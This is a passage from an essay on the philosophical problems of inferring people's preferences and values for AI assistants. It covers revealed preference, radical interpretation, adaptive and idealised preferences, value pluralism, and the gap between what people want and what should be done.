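But the terms depend on what happens if the villagers don't agree. The forty have to offer the sixty something if a majority vote decides, but the sixty may have to make the offer if each side has a veto. Choosing this fallback has much the same effect as choosing weights in Harsanyi's sum, and the villagers can't negotiate it without another fallback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that an agreement needs a fair starting point but don't say what makes one fair.

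Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply to the worry about disagreement in several ways. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, people can use different ones, so Ruth's assistant and Dan's can follow different instructions. This removes much of the need for aggregation and probably covers a large share of what people want from an assistant, but it doesn't cover a car that has to share the road. Where people haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following norms that those people *would* agree on. But to work those out, a machine would have to infer what everyone wants and predict how they would compromise, which brings back the problems of inference and of how much each person's wishes should count.

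In 2017, a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars must not use age to choose between victims. But visitors to the crash website mostly chose to save the young. If the public had negotiated the rule, a minority of old people might have held out for it, and their success would have depended on whether they had a veto.

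## Philosophical arguments about preferences and values

Voting, adding up preferences and negotiating can all resolve conflicts between people's preferences, but these methods assume that people have preferences and that satisfying them is worthwhile. Philosophers have questioned both assumptions.

### What a preference is

An economist who says that Ruth prefers tea could mean one of two things. A *behaviourist* means only that she chooses tea when she could have coffee. A *mentalist* means that she has a state of mind that, together with her beliefs, causes her to choose tea. Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism. They treat preferences like electrons, which physicists consider real although nobody sees them directly.

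Behaviourism concerns only the technical vocabulary of economics, so it is less strange than it sounds. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that a behaviourist can tell a waiter she prefers red wine, meaning her state of mind, and use "prefer" at work to describe a pattern of choices. This definition appeals to people who have only records of choices, because they do not have to infer anything behind them.

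The main objection to inferring preferences from choices is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example Beck discusses, someone eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who infers a preference for wasabi will expect him to do it again. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) concludes that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. In his view, its defenders reasonably wanted economics to be testable, but this led them to a mistaken ban on mentioning states of mind.

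The economist Amartya Sen showed that the options a person is offered can change what they believe. In an example from his 1993 paper *Internal Consistency of Choice*, someone would rather have tea at a distant acquaintance's house than go away, but leaves if the acquaintance offers him a choice of tea or cocaine. His choices look contradictory because he prefers tea to leaving only when cocaine is not offered, but he has learned something about his host from the offer.

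Knowing what someone believes can also help explain behaviour that seems pointless. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a person who has just seen a coin land heads six times. She arranges to get blueberries if the next toss is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails, she does the reverse. If she believes a run of one result makes the other more likely, she is attaching blueberries to the result she thinks is more likely, so she must prefer them. An observer who didn't suspect this mistake would learn nothing from her choices about which berries she prefers.

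Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that economists need to know about beliefs, but only to describe a person's options. The description has to fit what the person believes and include any feature that would change her choice if she thought it was present or absent. A man who takes a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado cream has therefore chosen "a spoonful of avocado cream", and his preference can still be just a pattern in his choices between options described this way. Beck replies that the features that change someone's choices are the ones she cares about, so the economist is using information about her motives without calling it that.

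Thoma could answer that an economist can find these features by experiment, for example by changing the label on the jar, without asking why they matter. But even on her account, nobody can infer a preference from behaviour without knowing something about beliefs.

Behaviourists also have trouble explaining choices. On their view, "Ruth chose tea because she prefers tea" seems to mean only that she chose tea because she chooses tea. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by bringing many cases under one pattern, without citing causes. That may be enough for an economist summarising a market, but an assistant has to help in new situations, where the pattern so far can mislead it. Beck discusses someone who drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. For an observer who sees her only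 on ordinary days, "she always prefers coffee" summarises her choices perfectly, but it will fail on the day of a meeting because it leaves out part of what produces them.

### How to interpret a stranger

An observer therefore can't infer Ruth's preferences without knowing her beliefs, or her beliefs without knowing her preferences, as in the case of her never going to the dentist. Philosophers call the task of working out both from scratch *radical interpretation*. Donald Davidson made it harder by supposing that the interpreter doesn't know the person's language either. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argues that the interpreter must work out what people mean and what they believe at the same time, and he uses decision theory as a model.

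Frank Ramsey showed in the 1920s how an observer could infer both beliefs and desires from a person's choices. Suppose Ruth doesn't mind whether she gets cake on heads and nothing on tails, or the other way round. If she maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent to cake, she must think heads and tails equally likely. The observer can then use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a biscuit and a coin toss for the cake, the biscuit is worth half as much to her as the cake. Her choices between bets on the weather with these prizes would then show how likely she thinks rain is.

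This works only because the observer assumes she is trying to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse explanation would fit the same bets just as well.

Lewis (1974) gives the interpreter much better evidence. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what causes what inside him, and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of Lewis's principles count against the idea that Karl always pursues what he wants least. Under the *rationalisation principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour a sensible way to get what he wants. Under the *principle of charity*, he should believe and want roughly what we would in his place, assuming he shares our basic values and way of learning from evidence.

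But the principles can conflict. When Ruth eats cake at nine o'clock, the rationalisation principle favours the explanation that she wants cake. The principle of charity might favour the explanation that she cares about her health, as we would, and gives in to temptation. To choose between these explanations, an interpreter has to decide how much irrationality to accept in return for more familiar desires.

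It is also unclear what kind of claim the principle of charity is. It could be an ordinary factual assumption that people resemble each other. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits that he stated the problem in an "unduly individualistic way", since Karl belongs to a kind, and facts about other people can help us interpret him. But we have to interpret those people too. The only desires anyone knows about without interpreting behaviour are their own, which is a sample of one.

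Charity could instead be part of the definition of desire, so that wanting something just means having a desire for it under the best charitable interpretation of your life. It would then be a misuse of the word "wanted" to claim that Ruth has always wanted to starve and has eaten three meals a day by mistake. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objects to Davidson's use of charity. He argues that if interpretation guaranteed that people's beliefs were mostly true, sceptical worries about the external world could not arise, which is absurd. The objection seems weaker for desires, because we can imagine somebody who is deceived about nearly everything, but it is hard to imagine somebody who wants things and never shows any tendency to pursue them.

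According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the argument for indeterminacy implies that no way of working out what someone means and believes is uniquely correct. If the same is true of desires, and two interpretations of Ruth are equally good, then under this definition there is no further fact about whether she really wants the cake, and more data would not help a machine find out.

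Charity may also involve a value judgement, because somebody has to decide which basic values everyone supposedly shares. If a monk owns nothing and eats once a day, an interpreter who values comfort might conclude that he is ill and call a doctor, while another monk would conclude that he is devout and leave him alone.

Charity as a definition deals well with bizarre explanations, such as that Ruth wants to starve but has failed to all her life. But an assistant is more likely to meet cases like the cake and the monk, where several sensible explanations remain. It must then consider which mistake would be worse for the person, which is a question of value.

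### Whether people benefit from getting what they prefer

Knowing exactly what a person prefers wouldn't show that a machine should provide it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Gabriel sees no clear reason to give revealed preferences authority. People prefer some things that harm them, and some of their preferences are malicious or are about how other people should live. People also lower their hopes to suit their circumstances. And past choices reveal little about what people would want in rare situations, such as emergencies, where a mistake could matter most.

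Addiction is the most familiar example of a harmful preference, though some economists deny that addicts are making a mistake. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts plan ahead and weigh the future harm against the pleasure. This theory has difficulty explaining why some smokers restrict their own choices. In a 2010 study, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. A consistent planner has no reason to open an account in which she can only lose money, but 11% of the smokers signed up. Smokers who were offered the account were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't. The other 89% may have been happy to smoke or may have expected to fail.

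In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wishes that the craving didn't move him to act, while the willing addict is glad that it does. Both could take the same drug every day for years. Ruth has been trying to give up smoking for ten years, which suggests that she is an unwilling addict whose cigarettes satisfy a preference she doesn't value.

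*Adaptive preferences* are harder to detect because the person may have no regrets. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that someone whose life has offered few opportunities "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others. Suppose Hannah, the kitchen maid, had sincerely said she was content with £12 a year, and a machine could either pay for her to learn to read or buy her employer another carriage. She has never imagined being able to read and values the lessons at 1 unit, while he values the carriage at 5. Even if these units are comparable, a machine that satisfied the stronger preference would buy the carriage, and Hannah would lose out because she had learned to expect little.

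Ignoring every preference that has adapted to circumstances would be a mistake. A footballer who loses the use of his legs may come to love chess, and telling him that this love doesn't count would be insulting. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster distinguishes people who deliberately reshape their desires from people whose desires change without their noticing, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. A cautious machine could offer Hannah some reading lessons and then ask her again, rather than accept her first answer as final or decide for her.

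### Corrected preferences

A natural remedy is to count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and made no errors. This works well for the man with the wasabi. If he were well informed, he would want us to stop him, and he would agree that we should have as soon as he tasted it.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that economists who use this remedy imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. If that were right, removing the errors would uncover a consistent set of preferences. But suppose Ruth takes cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front, and fruit when the fruit is at the front. Even with perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, she might still feel more like eating whatever she saw first. Unlike the person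 betting on blueberries, who was wrong about a coin, Ruth isn't wrong about anything, so we have no grounds for calling one of her choices the error.

Hausman has replied that economists can correct mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. This seems right for false beliefs, but it leaves open what Ruth would choose in an ideal cafeteria, because even an ideal cafeteria has to arrange its food in some way.

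*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection. Some economists set aside choices made under distorting conditions, such as addiction, and others correct choices for biases or missing information. But a person's preferences don't determine which conditions count as distorting or how much information is enough, so the economist has to bring in a view of what makes a choice good or authentic.

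Gabriel adds that information doesn't make people kind or prudent. On David Hume's view, someone could be fully informed and reason perfectly about how to achieve his aims, and still aim to harm himself or others. Other philosophers think that reason also rules out worthless aims, such as spending your life counting blades of grass at the expense of your health and friendships, but they disagree about which aims reason requires. Gabriel finds less disagreement about people's basic interests, such as health, security and relationships. But interests don't settle what anyone should do either, since stealing may be in someone's interest.

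### Reasons and incomparable values

The cafeteria example suggests that people sometimes form a preference when they choose, rather than consulting one they already had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and they model a decision in three stages. Suppose Ruth is considering a job in another city. She first evaluates it separately for money, friendship and being near her mother, then weighs these evaluations against each other as far as she can, and then decides. A machine that records only that she prefers to stay can't predict what she will prefer if her mother decides to move too.

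Sometimes people can't complete the second stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country where you risk severe poverty and a secure country without political freedom. Someone might judge that neither is better, but also that they aren't equally good. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If the countries were exactly equal, an extra £100 in the secure one should make it better, so if the person still judges that neither is better, the countries weren't equal.

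A machine that assumes noisy rationality will misinterpret such a person. Suppose that £100 is worth 1 unit, β is 1, and people divide evenly between the two countries. If that meant the countries were equally good, adding £100 to the secure one should lead 73% of people to choose it. If people still divide evenly, the machine has to conclude that they don't care about £100 or that they choose almost at random. Both conclusions are wrong, because all of them would take the extra £100 if they could have it without changing country.

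Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how researchers treat values in practice. Of these papers, 79% didn't define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a substitute, and 53% treated values as unchanging. They found their sample through four well-known papers on training AI with human feedback or preferences, which probably raised the share that used preferences.

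The reviewers also had trouble applying their own categories. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of about 85%, but the figures they give for individual questions average about 70%. Agreement on whether a paper treated values as changing was only 51%. It was higher on the use of preferences (86%) and on whether a paper defined values (75%), so those findings are more reliable. Smart and colleagues mainly criticise the field and don't offer a complete theory of value.

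Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which record why people care about something as well as what they choose. The models also restrict what can count as a value. One model might accept only things that are part of living well, and exclude things people want merely as a means, such as wealth. Another might accept a new value only if it improves on an old one from the person's own point of view. For instance, someone torn between honesty and tact might find that respect for the other person explains when each should come first.

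In one existing method, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is about what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words were kind or supportive, rather than slogans or which outcome they favour. People who disagree about abortion might agree about this, but their agreement wouldn't show what they think the girl should do.

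Edelman and colleagues compare their restrictions to a grammar, which limits the form of a sentence but not what people can say with it. But their restrictions can also limit which values a model can represent. A miser may value wealth for its own sake, and a model that treats wealth only as a means will misrepresent him, though he can at least object because the restriction is explicit. Edelman and colleagues also want to separate values from tastes and passing fads, but someone has to decide which is which. They accept that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

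### Utility functions that include reasons

Defenders of utility functions can reply that utility covers more than goods and money. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow's requirement that the description of an option include "everything that matters to the agent". If Ruth values honesty, an option's honesty can add to its score, and an observer can see how much honesty matters to her when she admits a mistake to her own disadvantage.

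An example from Dietrich and List tests this reply. Someone who is too polite to take the largest piece of cake always takes the second largest. If the pieces weigh 80, 100 and 120 grams, she takes 100. If the largest is gone before she chooses, she takes 80. No utility function based only on size fits both choices. But suppose each gram adds 1 unit of utility and the embarrassment of taking the largest piece subtracts 30. The three pieces are then worth 80, 100 and 90, and the remaining two are worth 80 and 70, so she chooses the piece with the highest utility both times. If this explanation is right, she will also take the largest piece when she is alone, which an observer could check. Her reason does appear in her behaviour, and a utility function can represent it.

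The reply is less convincing as an account of how to infer reasons. If any feature of a situation can affect the score, an observer can explain every choice by giving its exact circumstances a high score, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy explanation. The observer can avoid this by considering only features that could plausibly matter to a person, such as rudeness, but drawing up that list already requires an understanding of human reasons.

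Incomparable values also require a change to the utility model. A defender of the model could use several utility functions and say that a person prefers an option only if all of them rank it higher. Some would rank the democratic country higher and others the secure one, and an extra £100 wouldn't change that. This represents the choice well, but it gives up the single score that most inference methods produce.

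A utility function also doesn't show whether a person endorses what it represents. Ruth's might show that her craving for a cigarette usually outweighs her wish to quit. We could write a second function for how she thinks she ought to weigh them, based on what she says and on her attempts to quit. Together, the two functions might describe her completely, but a machine would still have to decide which one to satisfy.

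### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps the machine should satisfy neither, and instead work out what Ruth would want after learning and thinking much more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In a simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so a helpful machine gives him box B. A more ambitious approach is to predict what Fred would want after years of reflection, when he might no longer care about diamonds. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and to be more careful where they conflicted or where it couldn't predict them.

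Philosophers have used idealised people to explain what is right or good. In 1952 Roderick Firth suggested that an act is right if an *ideal observer* would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, and has no personal interest in the outcome. In 1986 Peter Railton used an idealised version of a person to explain what is good for that person. His example is a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and wants milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

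In these theories, behaviour is only a starting point, so two machines with the same complete record of Ruth's life can reach different conclusions if they idealise her differently. Firth's impartial observer might want her to give her savings to strangers who need them more, while a better-informed Ruth might still want to spend them on her mother.

The order in which people hear arguments can also affect what they conclude. Suppose Ruth rates her support for a new law at 50 out of 100, and each argument moves her halfway to either full support (100) or full opposition (0). If she hears the case for the law and then the case against it, her support goes from 50 to 75 to 37.5. In the opposite order, it goes from 50 to 25 to 62.5. The arguments are the same, but she ends up opposing the law in the first case and supporting it in the second. Longer reflection might overcome this effect, but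 a machine inferring her values would need to determine when she had reflected for long enough.

The parts of the ideal can also interfere with each other. Suppose Ruth wishes she were more ambitious. If the machine first makes its imagined Ruth more ambitious and then gives her information about careers, she may want to become a barrister. If it first tells her what a barrister's life is like, she may stop wishing she were ambitious. Yudkowsky suggested that people's own wishes should guide how the machine extrapolates them. But the machine would still have to decide whether to follow the wishes of the present Ruth or an improved one.

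David Sobel and Connie Rosati have questioned whether anyone could be fully informed in the way some of these theories require. You can't know what it is like to live with a faith you have never doubted while also remembering life without it. Someone who had experienced every possible pleasure might find ordinary life unbearably dull, which would make her a poor judge of what was good for Ruth.

These problems affect some extrapolations more than others. Almost any procedure would lead us to give Fred box B, take the wasabi away and offer Lonnie water. A machine could limit itself to cases where many reasonable procedures give the same answer. More ambitious extrapolations would be hard to check, because nobody can ask the idealised Ruth whether the machine has described her correctly.

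### From what people want to what should be done

Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality moved from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be, without explaining how. Gabriel applies the point to machines that learn from human behaviour. People could be mistaken in what they do and believe, so a machine can't become ethical just by learning from their choices.

Suppose Ruth's assistant reasons from her morning cigarette to an order at the tobacconist's. Each step needs a premise:

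| Step | Premise | What data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth smokes every morning, so she prefers to smoke | Her choices express her preferences | What else she does and says |
| She prefers to smoke, so smoking is good for her | It is good for people to get what they prefer | How smoking affects her health, and whether she regrets it |
| Smoking is good for her, so the assistant should buy cigarettes | An assistant should do whatever is good for its user | Who else breathes the smoke |

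The first premise is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs. The other two are about what is good and what should be done. Even if a survey found that 95% of people accept them, it would only establish that people hold these beliefs. To conclude that the assistant should follow the majority, we would need the further premise that it should do what most people think is right.

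One way to try to close the gap is to define "good for Ruth" as "what a better-informed Ruth would want for herself". What is good for her would then be a fact about psychology, which data could in principle help to establish. But somebody could know what the better-informed Ruth would want and still sensibly ask whether it was good. The philosopher G. E. Moore used questions of this kind in 1903 to argue against defining "good" in terms of natural facts. Railton answers that two ideas can differ in meaning and still pick out the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. He may be right, but showing this would take a philosophical argument as well as data.

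*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A realist would argue that the missing premises are true, perhaps by testing them against clear cases or deriving them from more general principles. People's moral beliefs can then be evidence, much like eyewitness reports, if people are reasonably good at detecting moral truths. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution gives us reason to doubt this, because natural selection would have favoured useful moral beliefs whether or not they were true. Realists who want to treat shared moral beliefs as evidence need a reply to this argument, and they have offered several. They also have to accept that a whole society can be wrong, as many were about slavery.

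*Anti-realists* deny that there are moral truths of this kind. Many think that moral premises come from people's own commitments. An anti-realist designer who cares about people being able to run their own lives could build the assistant accordingly. She can condemn a cruel society without claiming to have discovered a fact that its members missed. Other anti-realists start from the commitments of the person being helped. If Ruth wants above all to see her grandchildren grow up, she has a reason by her own standards to stop smoking. Data about Ruth can reveal this commitment, but the designer still has to decide that Ruth's standards are the ones to follow.

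Gabriel thinks the dispute matters less for AI than it seems. A machine can only follow people's beliefs about value, whether or not there are moral truths behind them, and shared moral beliefs are useful because they help people cooperate. He therefore looks for fair principles that people with different moralities could accept. This would let realists and anti-realists work on the same machine, but they would still need to agree that fairness should decide which principles it follows, which a realist would accept as a truth and an anti-realist as a commitment.

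A realist might design Ruth's assistant to buy her cigarettes when she asks because he believes that people have a right to make their own mistakes. An anti-realist might design it to do the same because she cares about that freedom. Either could instead put Ruth's health first and use the same records of her mornings to build an assistant that refuses.
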